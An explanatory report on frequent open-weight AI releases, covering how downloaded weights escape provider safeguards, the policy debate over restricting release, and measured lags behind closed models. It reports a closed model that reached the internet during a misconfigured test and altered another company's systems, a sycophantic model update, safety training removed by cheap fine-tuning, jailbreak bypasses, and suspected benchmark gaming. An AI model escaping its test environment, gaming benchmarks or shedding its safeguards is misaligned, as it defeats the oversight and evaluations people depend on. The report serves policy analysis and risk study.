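# How frequent open-weight releases affect AI safeguards and international verification

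## Open weights, provider safeguards and verification explained

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download. Several laboratories, most of them Chinese, publish new open-weight models every few months, and the best of these trail the strongest models on the market by months rather than years. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its developer's filters and monitoring, and can train it further, for instance until it stops refusing harmful requests. Frequent releases therefore affect the safeguards that AI companies build into and around their models. They also affect any international agreement that would require states to check each other's AI development.

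### Weights, training and running a model

Modern general-purpose models are neural networks, which consist of layers of small, connected processing units. A weight is the strength of one connection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes training as a process of correction: the model works through an example, and if it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that it does a little better. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, the model goes through billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound over weeks or months. In post-training, developers refine the model by teaching it to follow instructions and use tools. Most safety training also happens at this stage, when the model learns to decline harmful requests.

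Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, does not change its weights. The computer loads the weights into memory and uses them to calculate an answer to the user's request.

Training a model takes far more computing power than running it. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger of those two open-weight models took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, which is equivalent to about 240 years on a single chip. The resulting 116.8 billion weights are stored in a 60.8-gibibyte file, which fits on a cheap portable drive, and the model runs on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model runs on machines with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory.

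Other open-weight models need much more hardware. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua in *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Compressed as tightly as gpt-oss-120b, it would fill about 1.6 terabytes and need about twenty 80-gigabyte chips just to hold it in memory. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) infer that at this size the risk of someone repurposing a model for harm comes mainly from well-resourced actors. They add that such an actor can pass the altered version on. People without the hardware can also rent an open-weight model from a hosting provider, a company that runs such models for customers on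 its own servers.

### Closed models and downloadable ones

A closed model stays on servers run by its developer or by a host the developer has licensed. Users reach it through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's own software send it requests and receive answers. Some companies also let customers adapt a closed model through the API, but the altered weights remain on the company's servers.

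Access to an AI system ranges from internal company use to a full release of weights, data and code. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) draws the critical line at the point where the public can download the weights. Until then, the developer can update its filters, cut off a user, monitor how people use the model or shut it down, but it can do none of these things to copies that others have downloaded.

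Journalists and companies often call downloadable models "open source". Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, calls the term an "imprecise but evocative shorthand". Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that places few conditions on people who use or change it. Most developers of open-weight models publish neither their training code nor their training data, so outsiders can alter the models but cannot repeat the training that produced them. Some developers also attach conditions to the licence, as Meta does with its Llama models. None of the sixteen notable releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) provides the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's standard definition calls for. Mozilla does mention a fully open release by a Swiss public consortium, which included the weights, data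 and training code.

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot recall them afterwards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. In August it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were later downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. If that model had had the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have replaced the copies people already had. OpenAI acknowledged in the model card that it could neither add protections nor revoke access after release.

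Taking down a model's files slows its spread but doesn't recall copies people already have. Bengio and colleagues consider removal from sites such as Hugging Face a significant barrier to casual malicious users, though a determined person can find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, recommends removing a harmful model and offering a safer replacement so that the old one falls out of use sooner.

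### Two layers of protection

Some safeguards are built into a model's weights. Developers can train the model to refuse harmful requests, or filter its training data to keep it from learning dangerous information. OpenAI, for example, removed material on hazardous biology before training the gpt-oss models. These safeguards remain when the weights are copied, but fine-tuning can remove many of them.

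Deployment-time safeguards run on the provider's servers. They include filters on prompts and responses, usage logs, identity checks, account bans, and the provider's ability to fix or withdraw a model.

DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model R1, measured the effect of one such safeguard. On DeepSeek's own service, software checks each user's request for sensitive terms. If it finds any, it sends the conversation to a second model, which checks it against written safety rules, and the service can then retract the answer. The researchers put 1,120 test questions in Chinese and English to R1 with and without this system, and another AI model graded the replies. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that 25.2% of the replies were unsafe without the system and 8.5% were unsafe with it. Much of the improvement came from outright refusals, which rose from 5.6% to 27.3%. The questions came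 from DeepSeek's in-house test of everyday harms such as discrimination, crime and privacy violations, so the results are weak evidence about help with weapons. A person who downloads R1 gets the model without this system, and DeepSeek advises companies that build services on it to add a similar one.

| Safeguard | While the model is closed | After download |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Part of the weights | Travel with the file; the holder can try to train them away |
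| Absence of dangerous knowledge | Part of the weights | Travels with the file; the holder can try to supply what is missing |
| Input and output filters | Run on every request | Stay on the server; if the developer also publishes a filter, the user can switch it off |
| Logging and monitoring | Show the provider how people use the model | Show the provider nothing about use elsewhere |
| Identity checks | Control who gets an account | Do not apply to someone who obtains a copy |
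| Account bans | End a user's access | Have no effect on a local copy |
| Later fixes | Reach all users of the service | Reach only those who install them |
| Withdrawal | Ends access for everyone | Stops some new downloads; existing copies still work |

The UK AI Security Institute considers filters that a developer publishes alongside the weights still worth having, because they guard against accidents and against misuse by people with little skill. Hosting providers can also restore filters, logs and identity checks for their own customers. Tse and colleagues count these providers and the sites that distribute the weights among the main remaining points of control. However, each host's rules apply only to its own servers.

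Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small, chosen set of data. People use it to adapt a model to a minority language or to medical note-taking, but it can also undo safety training. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It requires only those outputs, so abilities can pass from a closed model to an open one without anyone stealing the closed model's weights. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples.

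Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. To assess it before publishing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned a private copy to bring out the most dangerous biological abilities it could, then compared that copy with existing open models. On most tests at least one of those models came close, and OpenAI concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Frequent releases make this measure less reliable because each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk, each acceptable by itself, can add up to a substantial one.

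### Checking an agreement between states

Verification is how one party to an agreement checks that another is complying. Suppose two states promise to declare every training run above a compute threshold, meaning a set amount of computation, and to admit each other's inspectors. One state declares a data centre with 10,000 chips and reports that the chips only answer questions from the public. A training run as large as the one behind gpt-oss-120b would occupy all of them for almost nine days. The inspectors can count the chips, examine records of their activity, and look for a stretch of work that the declaration does not explain. Special hardware might help by confirming which programs a chip is running. Bengio and colleagues list such mechanisms among the available safeguards, but caution that they cannot catch every kind of threat and that some need specialised chips.

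The inspectors in this example can look for a large training run because it uses many chips for a long time. They have much less to find once a model has been published. If a laboratory in a third country, outside the agreement, releases the weights of a powerful model, thousands of people in the two states may have copies even though both states have fully kept their promise. Running a model the size of gpt-oss-120b takes one chip. Fine-tuning it takes a small fraction of the computation used to train it, probably far below any threshold the two states would have chosen.

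### From Llama to the Chinese laboratories

Through 2023 and most of 2024, the best-known open-weight models were the Llama series from the American company Meta. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's closed model o1 on several standard tests. By August 2025 a model from Alibaba's Qwen family ranked first among open-weight models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models that month, its first open weights since 2019, and Meta continued to release Llama models, but Chinese companies kept the lead, among them Moonshot with its Kimi models and Z.ai with its GLM series. *China's GenAI race shifts to open source ecosystems* (Wang, 2026) names Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Qwen as the companies through which China is building its own competitive approach based on open releases. Xinhua, citing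 data from Hugging Face, reported that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads there over the year to July 2026, the largest share of any country. Hall reports a similar pattern on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many different models, where seven of the ten most-used models in August 2026 were Chinese-built and open-weight. That count excludes people who go directly to a provider or run a model at home.

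American companies still make the strongest closed models, so their safeguards now operate alongside downloadable models from across the Pacific. How much protection remains depends on the answers to three questions. Does safety training last once anyone can retrain the model? What does a provider's monitoring still achieve when a user it turns away can download a model that is nearly as strong? And which promises about AI can states still verify when the weights of capable models are public?

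## Three positions on releasing the weights of capable models

Open-weight models became a political issue in Washington in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the model shocked Silicon Valley by coming close to the best American ones, and reports soon followed that US officials might bar American companies from using Chinese open weights. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, led an open letter against restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026), published on 24 July. Microsoft's later copy, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 250 signatories, including Google and OpenAI. Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models, was the only frontier laboratory to decline to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*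 (2026).

Even Anthropic rejects a general ban on open weights. The disagreement is about models with dangerous abilities, such as finding and exploiting security flaws. Some would forbid releasing the weights of any model above a certain level of danger, others would let developers publish them freely, and a third group would open access in stages as evidence of safety comes in.

### Restrict release above some level of danger

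Henry Papadatos of the safety non-profit SaferAI and Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, each supply part of the argument for restriction:

1. A developer cannot recall published weights, and anyone who holds them can strip out the safeguards.
2. Some abilities, such as hacking or helping to make a biological weapon, could do great harm without safeguards.
3. Attackers adapt faster than defenders, so publishing such an ability helps attackers first.
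4. Governments can reach the websites and cloud companies through which most people would obtain a forbidden model.
5. Therefore governments should have capable models tested before release, and nobody should publish the weights of one that fails.

In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos stresses that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. SaferAI had tested Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, whereas Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Another non-profit, Far.ai, found hundreds of general-purpose ways around the safeguards of two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Unlike Z.ai, xAI and Google can still repair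 their models for every user.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues mainly that open and closed models should be treated consistently. The Trump administration runs a voluntary safety review for AI models that apparently leaves out open-weight ones. During a 2026 cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because the testing company had misconfigured its systems, and the model then altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt that version from the tests a closed model would face merely because Meta will distribute it differently.

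A common objection to safety rules for open models is that they are pointless because users can remove the safeguards in minutes. MacCarthy accepts that users can do this. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and the model answered, though MacCarthy does not say whether the answer was correct. But people can also fine-tune the safety features out of closed models, and MacCarthy does not think this is a good reason to leave them out of either kind of model from the start.

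Enforcement is a harder problem. The AI reporter Tony Peng argues that weights spread around the world within minutes, so an American ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers. MacCarthy replies that governments ban guns and copyright infringement even though some people break those laws. Most people would need a site such as Hugging Face to download a forbidden model, or a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft to run it, and both are subject to American law. A ban would push the model onto sites that ordinary businesses avoid. It would do less to stop a determined attacker abroad, and for that MacCarthy relies on cooperation with China. He argues that the United States would have more leverage in those talks if it required every model to meet its safety rules before entering the American market.

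Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes a similar view of testing and, in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026), calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". The Chinese technology journalist Li Daili reports in 李 (2026), *Anthropic 否认支持禁止开源权重 AI，呼吁加强安全测试*, that Amodei wants mandatory tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would cover hacking, biology and whether the model's values match those its developers intended. Amodei considers open models potentially riskier, partly because developers can hardly monitor their use. He also wants tighter limits on chip exports to China and action against large-scale distillation.

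Supporters of restriction make large concessions. Amodei agrees with the industry letter that open models widen access and increase competition. MacCarthy calls a general ban "a terrible idea" and admits that closed models caused some of the most disturbing recent incidents. Critics doubt that these concessions are significant. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good, and notes that it has never released an open-weight model.

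### Leave developers free to publish

The letter's signatories, and several researchers who work on open models or computer security, put the opposite case:

1. Attackers already have capable open-weight models, and developers in other countries will publish more, so one further release adds little risk.
2. Defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models, without guardrails that block security work.
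3. Outsiders can inspect an open model and find faults that would stay hidden in a closed one.
4. Restrictions would leave the most capable AI in the hands of a few companies and push other users into places where nobody can monitor them.
5. Therefore governments should leave release free and respond to harms that people can demonstrate.

The marginal-risk argument concerns how much risk releasing weights adds. Saxe (2026) applies it to hacking in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*. Saxe argues that attackers have little reason to rely on a closed service, where a dedicated team may notice and block them. Open models trail closed ones by only a few months, and attackers can make them more useful than closed models by removing the safety training and fine-tuning them for attack. Saxe also argues that a skilled, well-funded group could already break into any organisation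 it wanted by older methods, and that AI tools for deceiving people into giving up access have existed for years without completely changing how attackers work. Papadatos treats the ease of removing safeguards as a reason to withhold weights, whereas Saxe concludes from the same fact that withholding them would protect little.

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, applies the argument to national policy. He argues that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to stop malicious people elsewhere from getting similar abilities.

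Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, made a testable version of the marginal-risk argument. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a closed model, and warned that the spread of its hacking abilities could have severe consequences. By autumn Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.3, which Lambert judged to have reached the same level. More than a month later, he saw little public evidence of change. He concluded that an open-weight Mythos would have caused more security incidents, but as "an acceleration" of existing trouble rather than a sudden jump. Many disclosures of critical software flaws followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by his original claim but admits he is nervous about it. He had written that the world would be "more or less fine", and now thinks this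 may understate an expensive, turbulent period of repair.

Lambert also describes how much work it takes to turn a flaw into an attack. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. An attacker would still need to put such a site online and draw victims to it. Lambert counts these steps as protection, although he concedes that the attack is feasible and could be serious.

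On the second premise, Saxe points out that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and control the software under attack, so they can search it for flaws before releasing it. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after closed models refused to help investigate a break-in at the company. "We defended ourselves with an open model," its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said in an interview quoted by The Next Web. Delangue also argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions more, a claim Papadatos calls overstated.

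The argument that outsiders can inspect open models comes partly from open-source software, which now runs much of the internet. The industry letter argues that closed models can suffer break-ins, misuse and failures that outsiders cannot detect, and that a wide community of researchers can find and fix faults in open ones. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) also considers open systems easier to evaluate. Without the training data and code, however, researchers cannot trace everything that went into a model.

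Many supporters worry as much about power as about security. The letter warns that a few closed models would become single points of failure and leave customers dependent on the models' owners. Brookings adds that a handful of dominant companies could shape regulation to keep rivals out. Stoica objects to so few firms controlling the most powerful systems, and Delangue told TIME in 2023 that the biggest risk in AI was the concentration of power and understanding.

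These supporters have interests of their own. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, observes that Nvidia gains when many companies train and run models and none is strong enough to design its own chips. Hugging Face makes its money from a platform for sharing models, and Nvidia is buying it, according to CBS News' *Transcript* (2026). Anthropic, on the other side, sells access to closed models. Artzi still thinks there are important arguments for openness, including the value of having many different models.

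*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) makes the most developed argument that restricting open weights could backfire. Vinicius Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, starts with countries that cannot train advanced models. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer the chips needed for AI. Most of the others can either send their data to foreign companies or download a model trained elsewhere. If governments cut off the downloads without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes expects people to keep using AI through unofficial tools, foreign clouds and suppliers beyond the reach of Western rules, where fewer people could see that use.

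Gomes supports this with evidence from related cases. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or knew that staff were using forbidden public AI tools. Both cases show people getting around restrictions, but neither involved a restriction on model weights. A closer precedent is the American attempt to limit exports of strong encryption in the 1990s, which failed because people could copy the code. Gomes thinks model weights are more like encryption than like the centrifuges that nuclear inspectors count.

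Gomes also argues that restricting weights addresses only part of the problem, because companies sell fine-tuning for closed models as well. He cites 2024 experiments in which Qi and colleagues weakened the safety training of OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. They did the same to Meta's open-weight Llama 2. MacCarthy cites this vulnerability to fine-tuning to argue that both kinds of model need safety reviews. Gomes infers that a rule about who may publish weights would not fix it. However, OpenAI can delete the altered GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Meta cannot do with an altered Llama 2.

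Gomes doesn't want unconditional release, however. He would move control to the chips, which would keep signed records of large training runs and check in regularly with an oversight body. For the most capable models, he would also tie each running copy to approved hardware. Users could then no longer copy and run those models freely, so this part of his plan is closer to restriction than its title suggests. He acknowledges that older chips would remain outside the system for years and that governments could abuse such controls to watch or shut down legitimate work.

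Other supporters make concessions too. The industry letter acknowledges that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including modified versions that are hard to trace. Brookings calls the complaint about missing guardrails fair, but adds that closed models' guardrails can block people from repairing security flaws. Saxe admits that stronger American open models would let attackers do more without being seen. He accepts this because he is more afraid of democracies running their computer systems on models under China's indirect control.

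### Release in stages and on conditions

Bengüsu Özcan, Alex Petropoulos and Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels research organisation, reject a single answer for every model. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Open-weight models differ greatly in what they can do, so one rule for all of them would be too strict for most or too loose for a few.
2. Developers cannot undo a release, so the evidence of safety must come first.
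3. Developers currently apply their own standards, and one can publish what another withholds.
4. Researchers and companies can use a model in ways that fall between a public download and no access.
5. Therefore a model should be only as open as its developer can show to be safe, by standards that all developers share.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times larger than others. Size is an imperfect guide to danger, but a gap that large makes "open-weight" too broad a category for one rule. The paper illustrates the lack of shared standards with two releases from May 2025. Anthropic flagged its closed model Claude Opus 4 as potentially posing a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1 scored higher on a combined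 measure of general ability, and anyone could download it. The paper acknowledges that general test scores do not match Anthropic's undisclosed measures of weapons risk. R1 may therefore have been less dangerous than the comparison suggests, but no common test existed to check this.

They would leave most models open. If a model exceeds an agreed danger threshold but still has clear scientific value, developers could give the weights only to researchers whose identity and purpose they have checked. Medical databases such as UK Biobank already work this way. Other researchers could use the model in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment where they can run experiments without receiving the weights. Government AI safety institutes and specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and critical infrastructure would help set the thresholds.

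The thresholds could also move as society's defences improve. In a shorter article, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call for stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA and better cybersecurity at power grids and nuclear facilities. With these measures in place, a developer might safely publish a model that would be too dangerous today. They object to OpenAI's marginal-risk test for gpt-oss because it relied on a "moving target" and no outsider oversaw the judgement.

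Concordia AI and Z.ai propose a framework that accounts for the needs of an open-weight developer. It considers who could realistically use a model as well as what the model can do, and it relies on hosting providers and download sites to enforce some conditions after release.

Z.ai used a modest form of staged release in August 2026. It held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, because it had found the model so capable at exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* judged that the release gave both sides of the debate more credibility. A leading open-weight developer had treated hacking ability as a reason for caution, but then published the weights anyway. The Centre's proposal goes further than a delay, since some models might never reach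 the public.

Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that if models become capable enough, a sound policy could leave most of the world without access to some of them. They agree with supporters of open release that the world had not yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse when they wrote in 2025, and that open models let schools, start-ups and governments use technology they could not otherwise afford. They also agree with critics that present safeguards are unreliable and licences offer little protection. For example, Chinese researchers allegedly used Meta's Llama models for military purposes, although the licence forbade it. Their proposal depends on research into stronger safeguards, which they describe as early-stage, and on shared standards that did not yet exist.

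### Factual disputes behind the positions

The lag between closed and open models affects all three arguments. If open-weight developers catch up within a few months, withholding one model gains little time, as Saxe and Stoica assume. A longer lag would give hospitals and software companies more time to prepare.

People in all three camps accept that users can now remove safety training cheaply, but they disagree about whether this will remain true. Özcan and colleagues hope that research will produce safeguards that keep working after release, so that more models could qualify to be released. Gomes expects software protections to stay weak and looks to hardware instead.

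Amodei and Saxe also disagree about the value of monitoring by providers. Amodei counts the loss of this monitoring among the main dangers of open weights. Saxe also wants companies to monitor closed models, but expects serious attackers to go elsewhere.

The three disagree more sharply about international control. MacCarthy believes that the United States and China can cooperate on narrow technical dangers, as they already do against child-abuse networks and online scams. Saxe doubts this because they have failed to cooperate over Taiwan, Iran and climate change. Gomes proposes an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Each view depends on how states could verify an AI agreement and which checks would still work after someone published a capable model's weights.

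It is also unclear whether developers will hold back dangerous weights when their competitors may not, and whether governments can force them to. Z.ai chose to hold its weights back for two weeks. MacCarthy thinks the law can do more, while Peng expects any ban to fail within minutes of a release.

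## How often open-weight models appear and how far they trail closed ones

Withholding a dangerous model protects people only until another developer publishes an equally capable one. How long that takes depends on how far open-weight developers trail the closed laboratories and how often they publish. Independent measurements of the gap range from about three to ten months and conflict on whether it is shrinking.

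### Releases from January 2025 to December 2026

The table lists the main open-weight releases by the date the developer published the weights. It omits small models and most minor updates. DeepSeek (2026) keeps a dated list of its own releases, and Epoch AI records most of the others up to May 2026.

| Weights published | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek |
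| 25 March 2025 | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | DeepSeek |
| 5 April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Meta |
| 29 April 2025 | Qwen3-235B | Alibaba |
| 28 May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | DeepSeek |
| 12 July 2025 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot |
| 25 July 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (July version) | Alibaba |
| 5 August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI |
| 21 August 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek |
| 30 September 2025 | GLM-4.6 | Z.ai |
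| 6 November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot |
| 1 December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek |
| 22 December 2025 | GLM-4.7 | Z.ai |
| 27 January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot |
| 11 February 2026 | GLM-5 | Z.ai |
| 7 April 2026 | GLM-5.1 | Z.ai |
| 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot |
| 24 April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4 Preview | DeepSeek |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai |
| 27 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot |
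| Two weeks after its August 2026 launch | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai |
| 17 October 2026 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 | DeepSeek |
| By 5 November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot |
| Unconfirmed (announced 20 November 2026) | Inkling 2 Mini | Thinking Machines Lab |
| Pending (online since 23 November 2026) | GLM-5.4 | Z.ai |
| Pending (online since 3 December 2026) | M4 | MiniMax |

From R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro, developers made 23 of these releases in 654 days, or about one a month. Moonshot alone released a new Kimi model roughly every three months. The pace may have slowed a little. 快科技's *开源AI第一 新版MiniMax M4.1已在路上* (2026) puts the usual interval between a Chinese developer's releases at two months, rising to three or four months in the second half of 2026.

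Developers have also begun to put models online before publishing their weights. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*). It launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*), and the weights were on Hugging Face by 5 November (TechNode, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*). Z.ai plans to release GLM-5.4's weights after "safety hardening" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.4*). MiniMax, another Chinese company, hopes to finish safety evaluations of M4 within weeks and then publish the weights (TrustList, *MiniMax M4*).

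Meta no longer routinely publishes the weights of its best models. It released Llama 4's weights in April 2025, but Epoch AI lists Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through an API. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch's general index, 3.5 points above Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 from the same month. Muse Spark 1.1 was also closed, but Meta may return to open releases with Muse Spark 1.2. Alibaba publishes the weights of many Qwen models but offered Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus only through an API.

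Other American developers have become more active. In *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) described their October survey of new open models as "Western open models strike back". However, of the releases after gpt-oss in the table, all those whose weights were definitely public by early December 2026 came from Chinese laboratories.

### Measurements of the lag

Epoch AI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have each estimated how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Epoch combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one index. AISI measures hacking ability and gave its first public estimate in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields. The table also includes a narrower test of visual reasoning and a separate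 hacking index, both from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Evaluator and date | What the tests cover | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | Average of leading models | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Assembling furniture from photographs | Leading models | About 7 months |
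| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, 2025 | Hacking | Releases from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Hacking, software, science, reasoning and mathematics | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |

Evaluators measure an open-weight model's lag by finding the date when a closed model first matched its score. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index in April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, which puts K2.6 at least five months behind. But K2.6's confidence interval, 148.4 to 159.3, includes the scores of both GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI launched three days after K2.6. An average over several models is more dependable than a single comparison. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site summarising Epoch's analysis,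 gives the average gap as 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) describes this gap as slightly larger than the three months Epoch found in October 2025. With so few leading models in each period, a change of one month is weak evidence of a trend.

AISI gave each model 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from ones that a data analyst with little security training could do to ones that need more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and could process up to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of words) per attempt. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. When AISI raised the token limit and used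 a larger set of 96 tasks, each open-weight model again did about as well as the same closed ones.

The open models did worse in AISI's simulated attacks on company networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a long chain of steps. On the main simulation, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier even when it was released. AISI is less confident in these results because it has only a few such simulations and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long task.

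CAISI borrowed its method from educational testing, where examiners use pupils' answers to estimate both how able each pupil is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats the models as pupils. If a model's ability is θ and a task's difficulty is δ, the model's chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

A model therefore has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI fits the abilities and difficulties to all the results at once, giving each of the five fields equal weight, and then rescales the abilities so that every 200 points triple a model's odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, so Opus 4.6 would succeed about three times in four on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. CAISI judged V4 Pro to be similar to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

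These estimates describe the largest open models, which most people cannot run at home. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

### Why the estimates differ

The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek itself reported, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI included tests whose questions had never been public, and on those the model fell well behind. V4 Pro scored 90% on a public set of graduate-level science questions, one point below Opus 4.6. But it scored 44% to Opus 4.6's 60% on a private test of moving software from one programming language to another, and 46% to 63% on a mostly private set of abstract puzzles.

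CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the science questions, so a faulty set-up probably doesn't explain the low scores on other tests. The remaining explanations are that DeepSeek reported the tests its model did best on, or that training prepared the model better for well-known tests than for unfamiliar work. In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark suspects something similar of Moonshot's Kimi K3. He describes a brittleness that "smells to me like 'benchmaxxing'", meaning that Moonshot may have tuned the model to popular benchmarks at the expense of more general skill. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, but CAISI's results for DeepSeek make the suspicion plausible.

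Evaluators also measure different things. AISI tests only hacking, while Epoch's general index and CAISI's tests cover a wider range of skills. CAISI compares American with Chinese models, which at present is nearly the same as comparing closed with open ones. But AISI and CAISI both tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, and their findings are closer than the headline figures of five and eight months suggest. Clark reads AISI's results as placing the model between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and CAISI matched it with GPT-5.

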